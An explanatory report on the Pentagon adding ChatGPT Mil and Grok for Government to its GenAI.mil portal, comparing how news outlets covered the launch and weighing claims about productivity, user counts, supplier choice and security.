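# Public reaction to ChatGPT and Grok joining the Pentagon's GenAI.mil

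## What the Pentagon launched on 31 August 2026

GenAI.mil is an internal website that gives the United States Department of Defense's workforce access to commercial generative AI. It opened in December 2025 with one chatbot, Google's Gemini. On 31 August 2026, the Pentagon added ChatGPT Mil, a version of OpenAI's ChatGPT, and Grok for Government, a version of the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI. Both are for unclassified work. More than three million people are eligible to use them, and the Pentagon says over 1.7 million had joined the site by the day the two chatbots were added.

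The official announcements come from the "Department of War", the name President Trump gave the Department of Defense by executive order in 2025. Only an act of Congress can change the legal name, as DefenseScoop, a military technology news site, noted in its launch-day report, *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal*.

### Who can log in, and with what information

When the site opened, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth emailed the whole workforce to say the tool was live on the desktops of "all military personnel, civilians and contractors", according to the message posted on Joint Base San Antonio's website. Lopez, in *ChatGPT, Grok Added to War Department's AI System Options*, an article for the Pentagon's own news service, wrote that the email also told all staff that Hegseth expected them to sign in, get to know the tool and make it part of their work "immediately".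 Training on the tool is free. By February the Army, Navy, Air Force, Marine Corps and Space Force had all adopted the site, and BGR's *The US Military Started Using An AI Chatbot* named the Coast Guard as the only service that had not.

Staff may type Controlled Unclassified Information (CUI) into GenAI.mil, but not into public chatbots such as the ordinary ChatGPT. Military Times (2026) defines CUI as sensitive government information that is not classified but still requires specific safeguards. "This is stuff that cannot be on a commercial model," a defense official said in Nextgov/FCW's *The US military gets its own ChatGPT today* (2026), so the department had to build a separate environment for the military version.

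The Pentagon grades such environments by Impact Level. Level 5 is the highest grade for systems that hold sensitive unclassified data. In debates over military AI, levels 6 and 7 refer to classified networks. All three chatbots on GenAI.mil have Level 5 accreditation. The grade concerns the security of the environment that holds the data, so it does not address concerns about accuracy or bias, and a chatbot in a fully accredited environment can still invent a citation.

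Getting a model to that point is slow, and a former defense official who took part in the tests called the process "arduous" in the same Nextgov/FCW report. To build the environment, the Defense Information Systems Agency, which runs the military's networks, finds the computing power, tracks users and their security conditions, and tries to anticipate what they will ask. Meanwhile, the National Security Agency looks for ways that attackers might get in or the model might get out.

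### ChatGPT Mil

According to the Department of War release, the core of the product is "chat, files, projects, and custom GPTs", with more features to follow. A project keeps the files and conversations for one piece of work together. A custom GPT is a version of the chatbot that a user sets up with standing instructions for a recurring task. A person familiar with OpenAI's work gave DefenseScoop the examples of filling out travel forms and responding to contracting opportunities. The Pentagon wants the tool for "document-heavy unclassified work" in planning, policy, logistics and administration.

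OpenAI had described much the same thing in February. Its *Bringing ChatGPT to GenAI.mil* (2026) listed summarizing policy documents, drafting procurement papers and generating compliance checklists. OpenAI also promised that data from GenAI.mil would stay inside the government environment and would not be used to train its public or commercial models. Before the launch, an OpenAI official suggested somewhat broader uses to Nextgov/FCW. Northern Command, the headquarters responsible for defending North America, might use the chatbot to plan disaster relief with the federal emergency agency FEMA, and logisticians might use it to reconcile supply and maintenance updates.

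On launch day, staff got ChatGPT with version 5.4 of OpenAI's model, according to DefenseScoop's source, who said they would "soon" get GPT-5.6 Terra. The source described Terra as the company's latest frontier model (one of the most capable general-purpose systems). The source also described an "Offline Search capability" that provides detailed citations and can be updated with new information. The name suggests that it searches stored material instead of the live web. Gemini on GenAI.mil, by contrast, grounds its answers in Google Search, according to the Pentagon's December announcement.

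ChatGPT Mil is also a different product from ChatGPT Gov, an earlier version for public agencies in general. OpenAI had made ChatGPT Gov part of a program called OpenAI for Government.

### Grok for Government and its many names

Grok's list of features is longer and vaguer than ChatGPT's, but apart from the military vocabulary, the two chatbots offer roughly the same things. According to the Department of War release, Grok has "deep-thinking inference" and three reasoning modes, Auto, Fast and Expert, which control how the model approaches a question. Users also get customizable workspaces, projects that persist between sessions, and reusable "playbooks" that "capture and scale institutional knowledge", which seems to mean saved ways of doing a job that colleagues can reuse. The examples are again office work, such as market research for people who buy equipment and supply chain management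 for logisticians.

The release does not give a version number for the Grok model, and xAI and SpaceX did not respond when DefenseScoop asked for comment. The release also does not mention X, Musk's social network. The Department of War's December 2025 announcement of the original agreement, *The War Department to Expand AI Arsenal on GenAI.mil With xAI*, had promised staff "real-time global insights from the X platform" and "a decisive information advantage". It is unclear whether the Pentagon dropped that feature, postponed it or merely left it out of the August release.

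Reports on the launch credit Grok to xAI, SpaceX, SpaceXAI or Starshield AI, all names that refer to Musk's businesses. xAI built Grok. SpaceX, Musk's rocket and satellite company, bought xAI in February 2026 in a deal that valued SpaceX at $1 trillion and xAI at $250 billion, according to Bloomberg Government's *Musk’s SpaceX Combines With xAI at $1.25 Trillion Valuation* (2026). In May, Musk said that xAI would stop being a separate company and become SpaceX's AI business under the name SpaceXAI. The change became official in July, according to ProPakistani's *Elon Musk’s xAI Officially Rebrands as SpaceXAI*.

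SpaceX was already using the name Starshield for its US government work before the launch, mostly for hardware. *SpaceX Wins More Than $6 Billion in Starshield Government Contracts*, from EconoTimes, describes awards for satellite communications and for tracking aircraft. "Starshield AI" looks like an extension of that brand to Grok. The names have kept changing since the launch. Chu (2026), in *Elon Musk rebrands SpaceXAI following Trump directive*, reported on 4 October that SpaceXAI would become SpaceXSI because Trump wanted people to use the term "Super Intelligence".

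### From the contracts to the launch

The Pentagon awarded contracts to four AI companies before GenAI.mil existed. In the summer of 2025 its Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office, which leads its adoption of AI, awarded OpenAI a contract worth up to $200 million. A few weeks later it awarded similar contracts, each with the same ceiling, to Elon Musk's xAI, Google and Anthropic, the maker of the chatbot Claude (Breaking Defense, 2026). The contracts were meant to broaden the Pentagon's experience with frontier AI, according to Lexington Institute's *Google Gemini First Out of the Gate for GenAI in the Military*. Fortune (2026) mentioned the awards to OpenAI and xAI in its report on the August 2026 launch, and a reader could easily mistake them for the price of the two chatbots.

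GenAI.mil opened on 9 December 2025. The Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office's *The War Department Unleashes AI on New GenAI.mil Platform* (2025) introduced Gemini as "the first of several frontier AI capabilities" on the site. An agreement with xAI followed within the month and set "early 2026" as the target for adding Grok. In January 2026, Hegseth announced at a SpaceX event that Grok would join the site. The Department of War published *GenAI.mil's Rapid Expansion Continues With OpenAI Partnership* on 9 February but gave no date for ChatGPT.

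Some coverage in February wrongly suggested that Grok and ChatGPT were already on GenAI.mil. Breaking Defense wrote that, of the four companies' models, only Claude was "not yet available through GenAI.mil", which implied that staff already had the other three. OpenAI's own statement could be misread in the same way, because it spoke of "joining the other frontier AI labs" on the site when Google was the only one there. A DefenseScoop report from the same week, reposted by the military networking office JTNC, correctly described Grok as planned for early 2026. As late as the morning of 31 August, Nextgov/FCW reported that the Pentagon had announced no deployment of Grok since signing the agreement. People who objected to Grok on GenAI.mil in the winter or spring were therefore objecting to a planned deployment.

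The Pentagon added Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro and 3.0 Flash to GenAI.mil in April, before ChatGPT and Grok joined, according to *New Google Gemini Models Added to Pentagon AI Portal, US Says* (Salcedo, 2026). *Pentagon adds Google’s latest model to GenAI.mil as usage soars* (Nextgov/FCW, 2026) reported that staff had by then used the site to build more than 100,000 agents, programs that use a model to carry out a task in several steps. In May, the Pentagon made agreements with AI companies for its classified networks, DW reported. Those agreements are separate from the August launch, which did not involve classified systems.

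ChatGPT also launched late, about eight weeks after the date OpenAI had expected, which Kelley and Konkel (2026) reported in June in *OpenAI’s ChatGPT to debut on GenAI.mil in ‘early July’*. In the first week of July, Edwards (2026) reported that more models were on the way in *Cameron Stanley*, an article named for the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer. On 31 August, the Pentagon announced ChatGPT before Grok, so the earliest stories, including those in Nextgov/FCW and Military Times, describe a launch of ChatGPT alone. Claude, which officials had once named among the models to come, was absent because of a dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon over limits on military use.

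Officially, the department has three chatbots to avoid "vendor lock", or dependence on a single supplier. Staff can also choose which one to use. The defense official who spoke to Nextgov/FCW liked Gemini for searching and ChatGPT for "more, like, text-based work", and Lopez suggested that users could now get "a first, second and third opinion".

On 23 September, *GenAI.mil attracts about half a million 'power users'* (Harper, 2026) still listed the same line-up of three. It also reported that James Mazol, the Pentagon's deputy undersecretary for research and engineering, told a conference that frontier models would also go onto the department's secret and top secret networks and into its Special Access Programs, which are even more tightly restricted.

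### How many people use it

The Pentagon usually reports "unique users", the number of different people who have used the site at least once. After Hegseth's email, that number was likely to be high whatever people thought of the tool, and it doesn't show how often they came back. In June, DefenseScoop's *1.5M people use GenAI.mil, Pentagon CTO says* (2026) reported the count from Emil Michael, the department's chief technology officer, but The Next Web's *The Pentagon’s AI platform went from 80,000 users to 1.5 million* called the same people "daily users". Mazol, however, said in September that about half a million people were using generative AI "pretty much every day".

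Sources also differ on what the starting figure of 80,000 counts. The Next Web gave it as the number of people on GenAI.mil at its launch. Mazol gave it as the number of people in the department working with generative AI when the second Trump administration began, almost a year before GenAI.mil existed. Mazol said they were using "homebrew, bespoke models".

In late June the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office reported "tens of millions of prompts" from over 1.6 million people in the site's first six months, or roughly 12 to 60 prompts per person on average. Since regular users must account for a large part of the total, many of the 1.6 million probably tried the site a few times and then stopped.

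The first count in the table below comes from a February report in DefenseScoop.

| When (2026) | People who had used GenAI.mil | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Early February | 1.1 million | DefenseScoop |
| May | over 1.3 million | DW |
| Mid-June | 1.5 million | DefenseScoop |
| Late June | over 1.6 million | Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office |
| Early July | 1.7 million | Edwards |
| 31 August | over 1.7 million | Department of War |
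| 22 September | 1.7 million | Harper |

The 1.7 million figure is 57 percent of a workforce of three million. The Next Web put the workforce at 3.5 million, which would lower the share to just under half. Official statements differ on whether the three million includes contractors, who can also log in.

The reported number of people who had ever used GenAI.mil stayed at 1.7 million from early July until late September, even though ChatGPT and Grok were added during that time. Mazol gave that figure on 22 September. Two days later, *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week* (Graham, 2026) attributed the higher number to a top defense official. If both figures count people, at least one is wrong, because one week's users cannot outnumber everyone who has ever used the site. Mazol's figure was most likely out of date, as it had not changed in eleven weeks. The weekly figure may instead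 count visits, in which case it would be compatible with the older total and would be little help in estimating how many new people ChatGPT and Grok had brought in.

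## How news outlets in the United States and abroad presented the launch

The military news site Defense One published the first report on the launch at 9 a.m. Washington time on 31 August 2026, before the Pentagon announced it. Nextgov/FCW, its sister site, ran the same text. By the next morning, outlets in India, Turkey, Ukraine and China had also covered the launch. Most reports treated the two chatbots as office software for a very large employer and took their descriptions of the tools from the Pentagon's press releases. Few reports included any criticism, and the headlines often sounded more warlike than the articles.

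### "Warfighter needs" in the headlines

The Pentagon usually uses "warfighter" to mean any service member, whatever their job. The press release on ChatGPT Mil called the product "tailored to warfighter needs" just before listing its office features. The phrase appeared in TechRadar's headline, *Pentagon launches ChatGPT and Grok models tailored to 'warfighter needs'*, and at the end of a long Fortune headline, *The Pentagon is giving 3 million military and civilian workers access* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026). Both headlines also applied it to Grok, whose own press release promised "immediate productivity gains" for "the warfighter". Gizmodo used only the word "warfighters" in its headline, *US Military Rolls Out Custom Versions of ChatGPT and Grok for ‘Warfighters’*.

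Those three were exceptions. PULSE's *The Pentagon now has its own version of ChatGPT and Grok* (2026), a page that groups coverage of a single event, lists headlines from The Hill, Quartz, TechCrunch and others. With those from the outlets discussed below, there are 21 different headlines from the first days, counting each article once. Eight contain the word "military", including The Hill's "Pentagon brings on Grok and ChatGPT for military use". None contains "unclassified", so a person who read only headlines would not have learned of that limit.

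The Pentagon's own news service used the word "warfighters" more carefully. Lopez changed the key phrase to "tailored to warfighters and department personnel needs" and described Grok's productivity gains as going to "warfighters and department civilians". This wording better describes a workforce that includes hundreds of thousands of civilian employees.

PULSE wrote its summary from headlines alone and labelled it "fact-checked", but mistakenly reported that the Pentagon had just launched GenAI.mil itself, which was almost nine months old. Of the fifteen items PULSE listed, three were Pentagon press releases and at least two were reprints, so there was less coverage than the list suggested.

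### Twelve reports compared

The table below compares twelve reports from the week of the launch. Four come from outlets for people who work in or around defense: Nextgov/FCW, DefenseScoop, Military Times' *The military's ChatGPT is now live via the Pentagon's GenAI platform* (2026), and ClearanceJobs, a site for people with security clearances. SecureWorld (2026) is for cybersecurity professionals. The table also includes TechRadar, Gizmodo and eWeek's *Pentagon Adds ChatGPT Mil and Grok to Its Secure AI Platform* (2026) from the technology press, Fortune from the business press, and NOTUS's *Pentagon Broadens AI Tools to Include ChatGPT and Grok* from the Washington political press. The last two reports are from technology sites abroad: InternetUA's *Пентагон отримав власні версії ChatGPT і Grok* (2026) in Ukraine and IT之家's *美国五角大楼部署定制版ChatGPT和Grok AI助手* (2026) in China.

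These twelve reports were chosen to cover a range of readerships. They are not a random sample, so the counts apply only to them. An "outside critic" here is someone who objected to the launch and works for neither the Pentagon nor the AI companies.

| Outlet | Country | Headline and opening | Unclassified limit | Anthropic | Outside critic quoted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nextgov/FCW (Defense One) | US | "The US military gets its own ChatGPT today"; opens with ChatGPT joining Gemini | Yes | Yes | No |
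| DefenseScoop | US | "Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal"; opens with the wider choice of tools | Yes | Yes | No |
| Military Times | US | "The military's ChatGPT is now live via the Pentagon's GenAI platform"; opens with ChatGPT alone | Yes | No | No |
| ClearanceJobs | US | Opens with the Pentagon's continuing AI "push" | Yes | No | Two analysts, one with warnings |
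| SecureWorld | US | Opens with the launch of Grok | Yes | Yes | No, but describes earlier objections |
| Gizmodo | US | "US Military Rolls Out Custom Versions of ChatGPT and Grok for ‘Warfighters’"; opens with the military going "all in on AI" | Yes | Yes | No |
| TechRadar | UK | "Pentagon launches ChatGPT and Grok models tailored to 'warfighter needs'"; opens with the same phrase | No | Yes | No |
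| eWeek | US | "Pentagon Adds ChatGPT Mil and Grok to Its Secure AI Platform"; opens with two more assistants for the workforce | Yes | Yes | No |
| Quiroz-Gutierrez (Fortune) | US | "The Pentagon is giving 3 million military and civilian workers access…"; opens with access for service members | Yes | Yes | No |
| NOTUS | US | "Pentagon Broadens AI Tools to Include ChatGPT and Grok"; opens with tools for "sensitive, unclassified work" | Yes | Yes | No |
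| InternetUA | Ukraine | "The Pentagon got its own versions of ChatGPT and Grok" (translated); opens with versions adapted for the military and officials | No | No | No |
| IT之家 | China | "US Pentagon deploys custom ChatGPT and Grok AI assistants" (translated); opens with everyday unclassified tasks | Yes | No | No |

Ten of the twelve outlets mentioned that the tools are for unclassified work or information. The exceptions were TechRadar, which did mention routine and document-heavy tasks, and InternetUA, which wrote only of an environment that needs extra security. NOTUS put the limit in both the subheading and the first sentence, while DefenseScoop, whose readers probably know what GenAI.mil is for, first mentioned it about halfway down.

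All ten English-language articles use the Pentagon's phrase "document-heavy" to describe ChatGPT Mil's work, while seven quote the releases' language about warfighters. The coverage's military emphasis therefore came mostly from headlines and openings, and anyone who read a whole article would have come away thinking of logistics and administration.

The outlets also wrote for different readers. Military Times told sailors and Marines that a January Navy memorandum had already made GenAI.mil the department's required generative AI platform for sensitive unclassified work and had told commands to switch to it by 30 April. It also reported that Navy rules allow staff to enter controlled unclassified information (CUI) into the chatbot, but not personally identifiable information or protected health information. eWeek, which writes for companies that buy software, used the launch to offer governance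 advice, recommending that businesses set rules for which model to use for which task.

### Who spoke to reporters

Almost everyone the twelve reports quote about the tools had a stake in them, and the reports gave anonymity mostly to people promoting the product. The defense official and the OpenAI official who described ChatGPT Mil to Nextgov/FCW asked for anonymity because the announcement was not yet public. DefenseScoop quoted a person familiar with OpenAI's work and an unnamed "War Department official" who said the department was "moving at wartime speed". Quiroz-Gutierrez cited a similar pair of sources.

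Four of the twelve reports cite Joe Larson, who runs OpenAI's government business, as saying that the tool makes unclassified work more efficient or that it comes with safeguards. Only DefenseScoop mentioned that Larson used to be a senior Pentagon official.

Grok had no equivalent spokesperson, so reporters mostly repeated the release's list of its features, whereas they could explain ChatGPT with examples such as travel forms. Several outlets printed "deep-thinking inference" without explaining it. SpaceX had not replied to DefenseScoop or Gizmodo when their reports came out, and OpenAI had not replied to Gizmodo either.

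NOTUS pressed the Pentagon harder than other outlets did, asking whether staff could use the tools for operational planning, intelligence analysis, targeting or decisions about the use of force. A Pentagon official replied that tools on GenAI.mil are certified for sensitive unclassified information, but did not address those activities.

ClearanceJobs was the only one of the twelve outlets to interview independent analysts, neither of whom opposed the launch. Roger Entner, founder of the research firm Recon Analytics, thought the Pentagon was right to use several suppliers. Irina Tsukerman, president of the threat assessment firm Scarab Rising, saw real benefits but warned that polished answers can make errors harder to spot.

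### Criticism from before the launch

Most of the critical material in the twelve reports predates the launch. Quiroz-Gutierrez retold a DefenseScoop story about GenAI.mil's opening day in December 2025, when staff saw a pop-up with the words "I want YOU to use AI" and a link. At least one senior Army official and their colleagues wondered whether hackers had put it there, until Hegseth's memo and some videos on social media showed that it was genuine. The episode shows that the original rollout was hasty, but it isn't relevant to ChatGPT or Grok, which joined almost nine months later.

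NOTUS reported the launch alongside a June 2026 warning about "shadow AI", meaning AI tools that staff use without permission. The warning came from the Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency, which vets people and companies that handle government secrets. It was not an objection to GenAI.mil, and an approved site with popular chatbots is one way to reduce such use. But Congress has also told the Pentagon to assess the cybersecurity risks of the tools it does authorize.

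SecureWorld, which included a section on "what people are saying", was the only one of the twelve outlets to mention Grok's record. It found the reaction to Grok more mixed than that to ChatGPT, "for reasons that predate this week's announcement". The only critic it named of the Pentagon's dealings with xAI was Senator Elizabeth Warren, who had objected in September 2025. It attributed other criticism to unspecified "commentary in the trade press".

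Grok received much more critical coverage in January, when Hegseth announced that it would join the Pentagon's networks. The headline of NPR's *Pentagon is embracing Musk's Grok AI chatbot as it draws global outcry* (2026) gave the controversy as much prominence as the news, and the article noted that Grok had made antisemitic comments and praised Adolf Hitler the previous July. None of the 21 headlines on the August launch mentions controversy over Grok. One likely reason is that the January announcement came in the middle of a scandal, while the August launch came with two press releases about office work. Reporters also had a newer controversy to cover, the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic.

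### Claude's absence, and Breitbart's "replaced"

Eight of the twelve reports mention Anthropic, and seven of those also mention a federal judge's ruling the previous week that the Pentagon had unlawfully designated the company a supply-chain risk. Gizmodo gave the subject close to half of its article. Fortune and SecureWorld both called Claude "notably absent". The ruling gave reporters a new reason to mention Anthropic's absence from the launch.

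Three outlets described the same negotiation, but their wording differed on which side had wanted a change. DefenseScoop wrote that Anthropic "insisted on stricter contractual guardrails", which might lead a reader to conclude that the company had asked for something extra. SecureWorld wrote that Anthropic "declined to remove safeguards", which might suggest that the Pentagon had. Gizmodo wrote that officials "pushed for language" allowing any lawful use.

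Breitbart, a conservative news site, said the new tools had "replaced" Claude. That is wrong for GenAI.mil, because Claude was never on the site. DefenseScoop reported that the dispute had "derailed plans to add Claude". The Pentagon had planned to add ChatGPT, Grok and Claude, so the first two did not take a slot meant for Claude either.

Other companies were moving into work that Anthropic's Claude had done for the Pentagon, but this was happening outside GenAI.mil. Gizmodo reported that Anthropic had been the only major AI company working with the department on classified systems before its talks with the department broke down, and that OpenAI and SpaceX were among the companies that soon afterwards made deals for classified networks. Staff were still removing Anthropic's products when ChatGPT and Grok joined GenAI.mil. eWeek cited a report in The Hill that Emil Michael expected to finish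 the removal by the end of September, though the ruling left the timetable unclear.

Other conservative and alternative outlets began their reports much as the mainstream press did. The Washington Examiner's *Pentagon launches Musk’s Grok for military use* (2026) was the only one of the 21 headlines to name Musk, and it did not mention ChatGPT. The article's opening included Grok's accreditation for "Controlled Unclassified Information at Impact Level 5", a phrase that means little to most readers. It also dated the contract with "Starshield AI" to more than a year earlier, but the company that signed it was xAI.

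Natural News, a site known for conspiracy theories and false health claims, published *Pentagon Adds Grok and ChatGPT to Military AI Platform* (2026). The headline is plain, and the first sentence correctly states that the tools are for "unclassified military use". The article's tags, which include "technocrats", "big government" and "weapons technology", show the site's attitude more clearly.

### Coverage in India, Turkey, Ukraine and China

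The foreign reports added little judgment of their own. In India, Free Press Journal's *US Department Of War Deploys ChatGPT Mil, Grok For Government On GenAI.mil* (2026) used copy from the news agency ANI that joins quotations from the two releases with sentences in the same promotional style. These sentences call the deployment of Grok "a milestone" and describe the accreditation as "ensuring compliance with strict security baselines".

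The Turkish technology site Webrazzi headlined its 2026 article *ChatGPT ve Grok, Pentagon'un yapay zeka platformuna dahil oldu* ("ChatGPT and Grok joined the Pentagon's AI platform"). The line below the headline gives the figure of three million military and civilian staff. Neither takes a position on the launch.

InternetUA reprinted an article from another Ukrainian site, itechua.com, that included some mild commentary. The article noted that having several models lets the Pentagon compare them and avoid depending on one supplier, which is the Pentagon's own argument. It also remarked that people thought of chatbots as consumer products only a few years ago, and that one of the largest U.S. government departments would now use them at scale. The article mentions no objections to the launch and has no Ukrainian angle.

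The most consequential addition came from the Chinese outlet IT之家 ("IT Home"), which wrote that neither model may be used for combat operations or targeting, citing the Pentagon's website. The portal ifeng ran the report with that sentence in bold, and Sina, another large portal, ran IT之家's text about half an hour later.

American reporting does not confirm such a ban. Nextgov/FCW had written that Pentagon and OpenAI officials said in background conversations that they "don't want" to use models on GenAI.mil for combat, which Military Times restated as "do not intend." A prohibition is a much stronger claim than either, and NOTUS found nothing in the ChatGPT announcement about whether staff could use the tool for targeting or weapons-related work. IT之家 may have turned the officials' preference into a rule, or may have relied on another official page. Either way, Chinese readers got a firmer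 assurance about the limits on these tools than the Pentagon gave NOTUS when it asked.

IT之家 reported that neither OpenAI nor xAI would train its models on government data. Military Times and Fortune reported that promise only for ChatGPT.

The English-language reports also contained smaller errors. TechRadar, like The Next Web before it, mistook unique users for regular ones, and wrote that 1.7 million people were "actively using" GenAI.mil. SecureWorld described three model launches within 24 hours, though it also correctly said that Gemini had been available since December.

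### Press coverage and public opinion

None of the twelve reports cites an opinion poll or quotes a member of the public. None includes reactions from service members or civilian staff who had tried the new chatbots, which is unsurprising because most of the articles appeared within a day or two. The space an outlet gave to Anthropic and the use of "warfighter" in a headline reflect the choices of reporters and editors, and are weak evidence of how many Americans approve of the launch.

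Polls on military AI in general would not settle the question either, unless their wording closely matched what the Pentagon had done. A person asked about "the military use of AI" may well think of autonomous weapons. Someone could oppose those but not object to a clerk using ChatGPT to summarize a policy document, or could support AI in combat but distrust Grok in particular. A useful question would have to name the chatbots and explain that they are for unclassified work, which none of the 21 headlines did.

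## The case for the launch, and doubts about accuracy and security

Pentagon officials and OpenAI made most of the public case for adding ChatGPT and Grok to GenAI.mil, and it was mainly about paperwork. Supporters also argued that staff should be able to choose between models, that the Pentagon should not depend on one supplier, that an approved tool is safer than a consumer one, and that rivals would not wait. Officials had already made most of these arguments for Gemini. Many of the doubts about accuracy and security also predate these additions and would apply to almost any chatbot.

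### The paperwork argument

Joe Larson of OpenAI said that ChatGPT would make unclassified work more efficient, "freeing up time and resources" for the military's mission. A person familiar with how people use OpenAI's products told Quiroz-Gutierrez that the vast majority of military work is unclassified, including a lot of routine document work in human resources, logistics and contracting. The source gave no figures, but some officers describe their work similarly. One told AFCEA, a professional association for military communications and electronics, that administrative tasks took "two to three hours" a day, and perhaps more.

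Some of this work comes from Congress, which required about 1,400 reports from the Pentagon in 2020, up from 500 in 2000, according to government figures cited in Rogelberg's *The Pentagon claims a 1,775% boost in AI use is paying off* (2026). Meanwhile, the department has lost staff. Jacob Glassman, a deputy assistant secretary of defense, said in April that "some really, really good people" had left through a federal resignation program, while the war with Iran was adding to everyone's workload. In DefenseScoop's *Pentagon uses GenAI.mil to create 100K agents* (2026), Glassman presented GenAI.mil as a way for the remaining staff to cope.

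A chatbot plausibly helps with this kind of work, but it is harder to say how much, because the Pentagon has published much more about how many people use GenAI.mil than about how they benefit from it.

### What "1.7 million users" measures

The count of "unique users", which MeriTalk repeated in its report on the launch, does not measure how much time people save or how good their work is.

The number of prompts gives a better idea of how much people use the site. In May, CDO Magazine (2026) reported a Pentagon count of 1.3 million users and more than 57 million prompts since the site opened. That is about 44 prompts per user, or roughly half a million per working day across the department. In June, Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, said that 1.5 million people were using AI "every day". Even at one prompt each, that would be about three times the average daily rate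 up to May, so his figure probably included everyone who had ever used the site.

Rogelberg's figure of 1,775 percent growth from 80,000 users also needs care. The military already had other chatbots, including NIPRGPT, CamoGPT and AskSage, and some of GenAI.mil's users must have moved from those. The Air Force said it was "phasing out legacy AI systems", according to Breaking Defense's *ChatGPT will be available to 3 million military users on GenAI.mil* (2026), and the Navy told its commands to switch.

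### Evidence of time saved

Michael's best-known example is a report to Congress that would take 200 hours of staff time, but only five if an employee loaded the source papers into the chatbot. The Next Web presented this as something staff could already do, but in the remarks DefenseScoop quoted, Michael did not identify a report or say who had timed the work. It is also unclear whether the five hours include checking the draft against its sources, which could easily take longer than producing it.

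Glassman told a similar story about a short-staffed team that used GenAI.mil and came back a week later with "the best report we've written in the past five years". Glassman did not name the report, and the praise came from the team that wrote it.

The most specific example comes from the Army's XVIII Airborne Corps. According to congressional testimony reported by SecureWorld (2026), GenAI.mil helped the corps write a complete operations order for an exercise in six weeks, when such orders traditionally take a larger staff six to nine months. This is one case, and the comparison is with how long the job usually takes, so other changes in how the corps worked could explain part of the gain.

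The Navy has come closest to measuring the effect properly. GovCIO Media & Research's *Navy Turns AI Adoption into ROI Competition* describes the AI Efficiency Challenge, which the Navy started in March. Participants time a routine task with and without AI, check that the quality has held up, and enter the results in a central Navy portal. The quality check matters because a fast draft full of mistakes doesn't save time. But people who found the chatbot useless have little reason to enter a contest for large savings, so the average entry would overstate the average benefit. The article also gives no total for the hours saved.

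Nobody appears to have published an audit or study of how much time GenAI.mil saves or how often its answers are wrong. The Next Web noted in June that the Pentagon had not disclosed error rates, accuracy metrics or any internal assessment of the site's output. Later that month the Pentagon's inspector general announced a review of recommendations about AI left open from five earlier reports (*Follow-up Evaluation on Artificial Intelligence Recommendations*, 2026), but it is not an audit of GenAI.mil. The Pentagon is also exempt from the public inventory of AI uses that other agencies must submit, according to GAO, Congress's auditing agency.

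Glassman has said there won't necessarily be "cold, hard metrics" for all the gains, and compared the problem to measuring what offices gained by replacing typewriters with PCs and Microsoft Word. His point is fair for the total gains across a department of three million people, but less convincing for individual tasks, which the Navy is already timing.

Outside the Pentagon, the General Services Administration (GSA), which handles property and purchasing for the federal government, says automation has freed up about 400,000 hours, according to Nextgov's *GSA’s AI adoption is driving significant time savings, officials say* (2026). That figure is an official's estimate and covers more than chatbots. Mack Institute's *Generative AI Adoption in the US Military* projected that generative AI could raise productivity across military and civilian functions by up to 17 percent. Rogelberg cited analysts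 who found that AI saves company workers up to an hour a day, but that overall productivity has barely risen, if at all, because too few people use it.

ChatGPT Mil therefore probably saves some people a lot of time on some documents. The evidence doesn't support any particular figure for the whole department.

### Choice of models and suppliers

The defense official who spoke to Nextgov/FCW wanted staff to have several models so they could use the one they preferred for each task. Before the launch, in December 2025, a defense official gave some support for this view, telling DefenseScoop that no model is simply better or worse for military work and that "they are all good at different things".

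The Pentagon has not published a comparison of the three chatbots on military tasks, so staff have to work out which one is good at what. eWeek pointed out that the Pentagon still needs rules for matching models to tasks and reviewing what they produce. Asking all three the same question, as the Pentagon's news service suggested, could expose a mistake if their answers differ, but they may all make the same mistake, so somebody still has to check the original document.

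A Pentagon official told DefenseScoop that the department was building a system that "prevents AI vendor lock". SecureWorld described the arrangement as a hedge against another dispute like the one with Anthropic. That seems right, if incomplete. If the Pentagon fell out with Google now, staff could switch to ChatGPT or Grok the same day, which they could not have done in July.

Staff who switch products might not be able to take their work with them. Staff built the first 100,000 agents on the site with Google's Agent Designer, and they can put similar work into ChatGPT's custom GPTs and Grok's playbooks. The more they build with one company's product, the harder it is to leave that company. Another defense official had warned in December that GenAI.mil looked like "a collection of stovepiped commercial products that you lock yourself into". "Stovepiped" means closed off from one another.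 Adding two more companies makes the Pentagon less dependent on Google, but it doesn't resolve that complaint unless staff can move their files and agents between the products.

### An approved tool instead of a consumer one

Some military staff were using public chatbots for emails, awards and performance reviews before GenAI.mil existed, and one official worried that government data was leaking into them. The Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency named data leaks among the risks of "shadow AI" in a June 2026 warning, NOTUS reported.

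Even cybersecurity officials can mishandle sensitive data. ITPro's *CISA’s interim chief uploaded sensitive documents to a public version of ChatGPT* reports that Madhu Gottumukkala uploaded the documents while he was interim head of CISA, the federal cybersecurity agency, although other employees of its parent department could not open ChatGPT. The uploads triggered automatic security features and led to an internal review.

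Supporters can reasonably argue that staff will use chatbots anyway, and that it is better for them to do so where the data stays in a government environment. Adding ChatGPT strengthens this argument, since many staff already know it. In its release, the Pentagon promised them "a familiar commercial experience".

An approved tool won't attract everyone, though. GenAI.mil works only on the department's unclassified network and requires a government access card, according to *Hegseth introduces department to new AI tool* (Lopez, 2025), so someone away from a government computer may still use AI on a phone. In a GSA study of its in-house chatbot, about 14 percent of those surveyed had not tried the chatbot but did use other AI tools. Some of those tools may have been approved, and findings from a civilian agency may not apply to the Pentagon. Similar evidence from the Pentagon would still help,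 but it does not seem to have published anything on whether unauthorized use has fallen since GenAI.mil opened.

### The argument from speed

When GenAI.mil opened, Michael said there was "no prize for second place in the global race for AI dominance". Hegseth told staff that mastering the tool would let them "outpace our adversaries". On launch day, an official told DefenseScoop that the Pentagon was fielding tools "faster than our adversaries can adapt". In March, the Navy wrote in a memo on its efficiency contest, "The bottleneck is no longer capability — it is adoption speed". The White House's AI Action Plan also calls for rapid military adoption.

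It isn't obvious how faster travel forms would help in a contest with China. The best answer is probably that staff learn by using the tools, so office work prepares them for more demanding work later. Michael said in June that the department was starting with simpler uses, and that these would grow as staff became more familiar with AI and the right policies were in place. But he also said the department was trying to catch up to "what's basic in the commercial world", a more modest goal than dominance. The argument is difficult to test because none of these statements compares the department with rival militaries in how they use chatbots in their offices.

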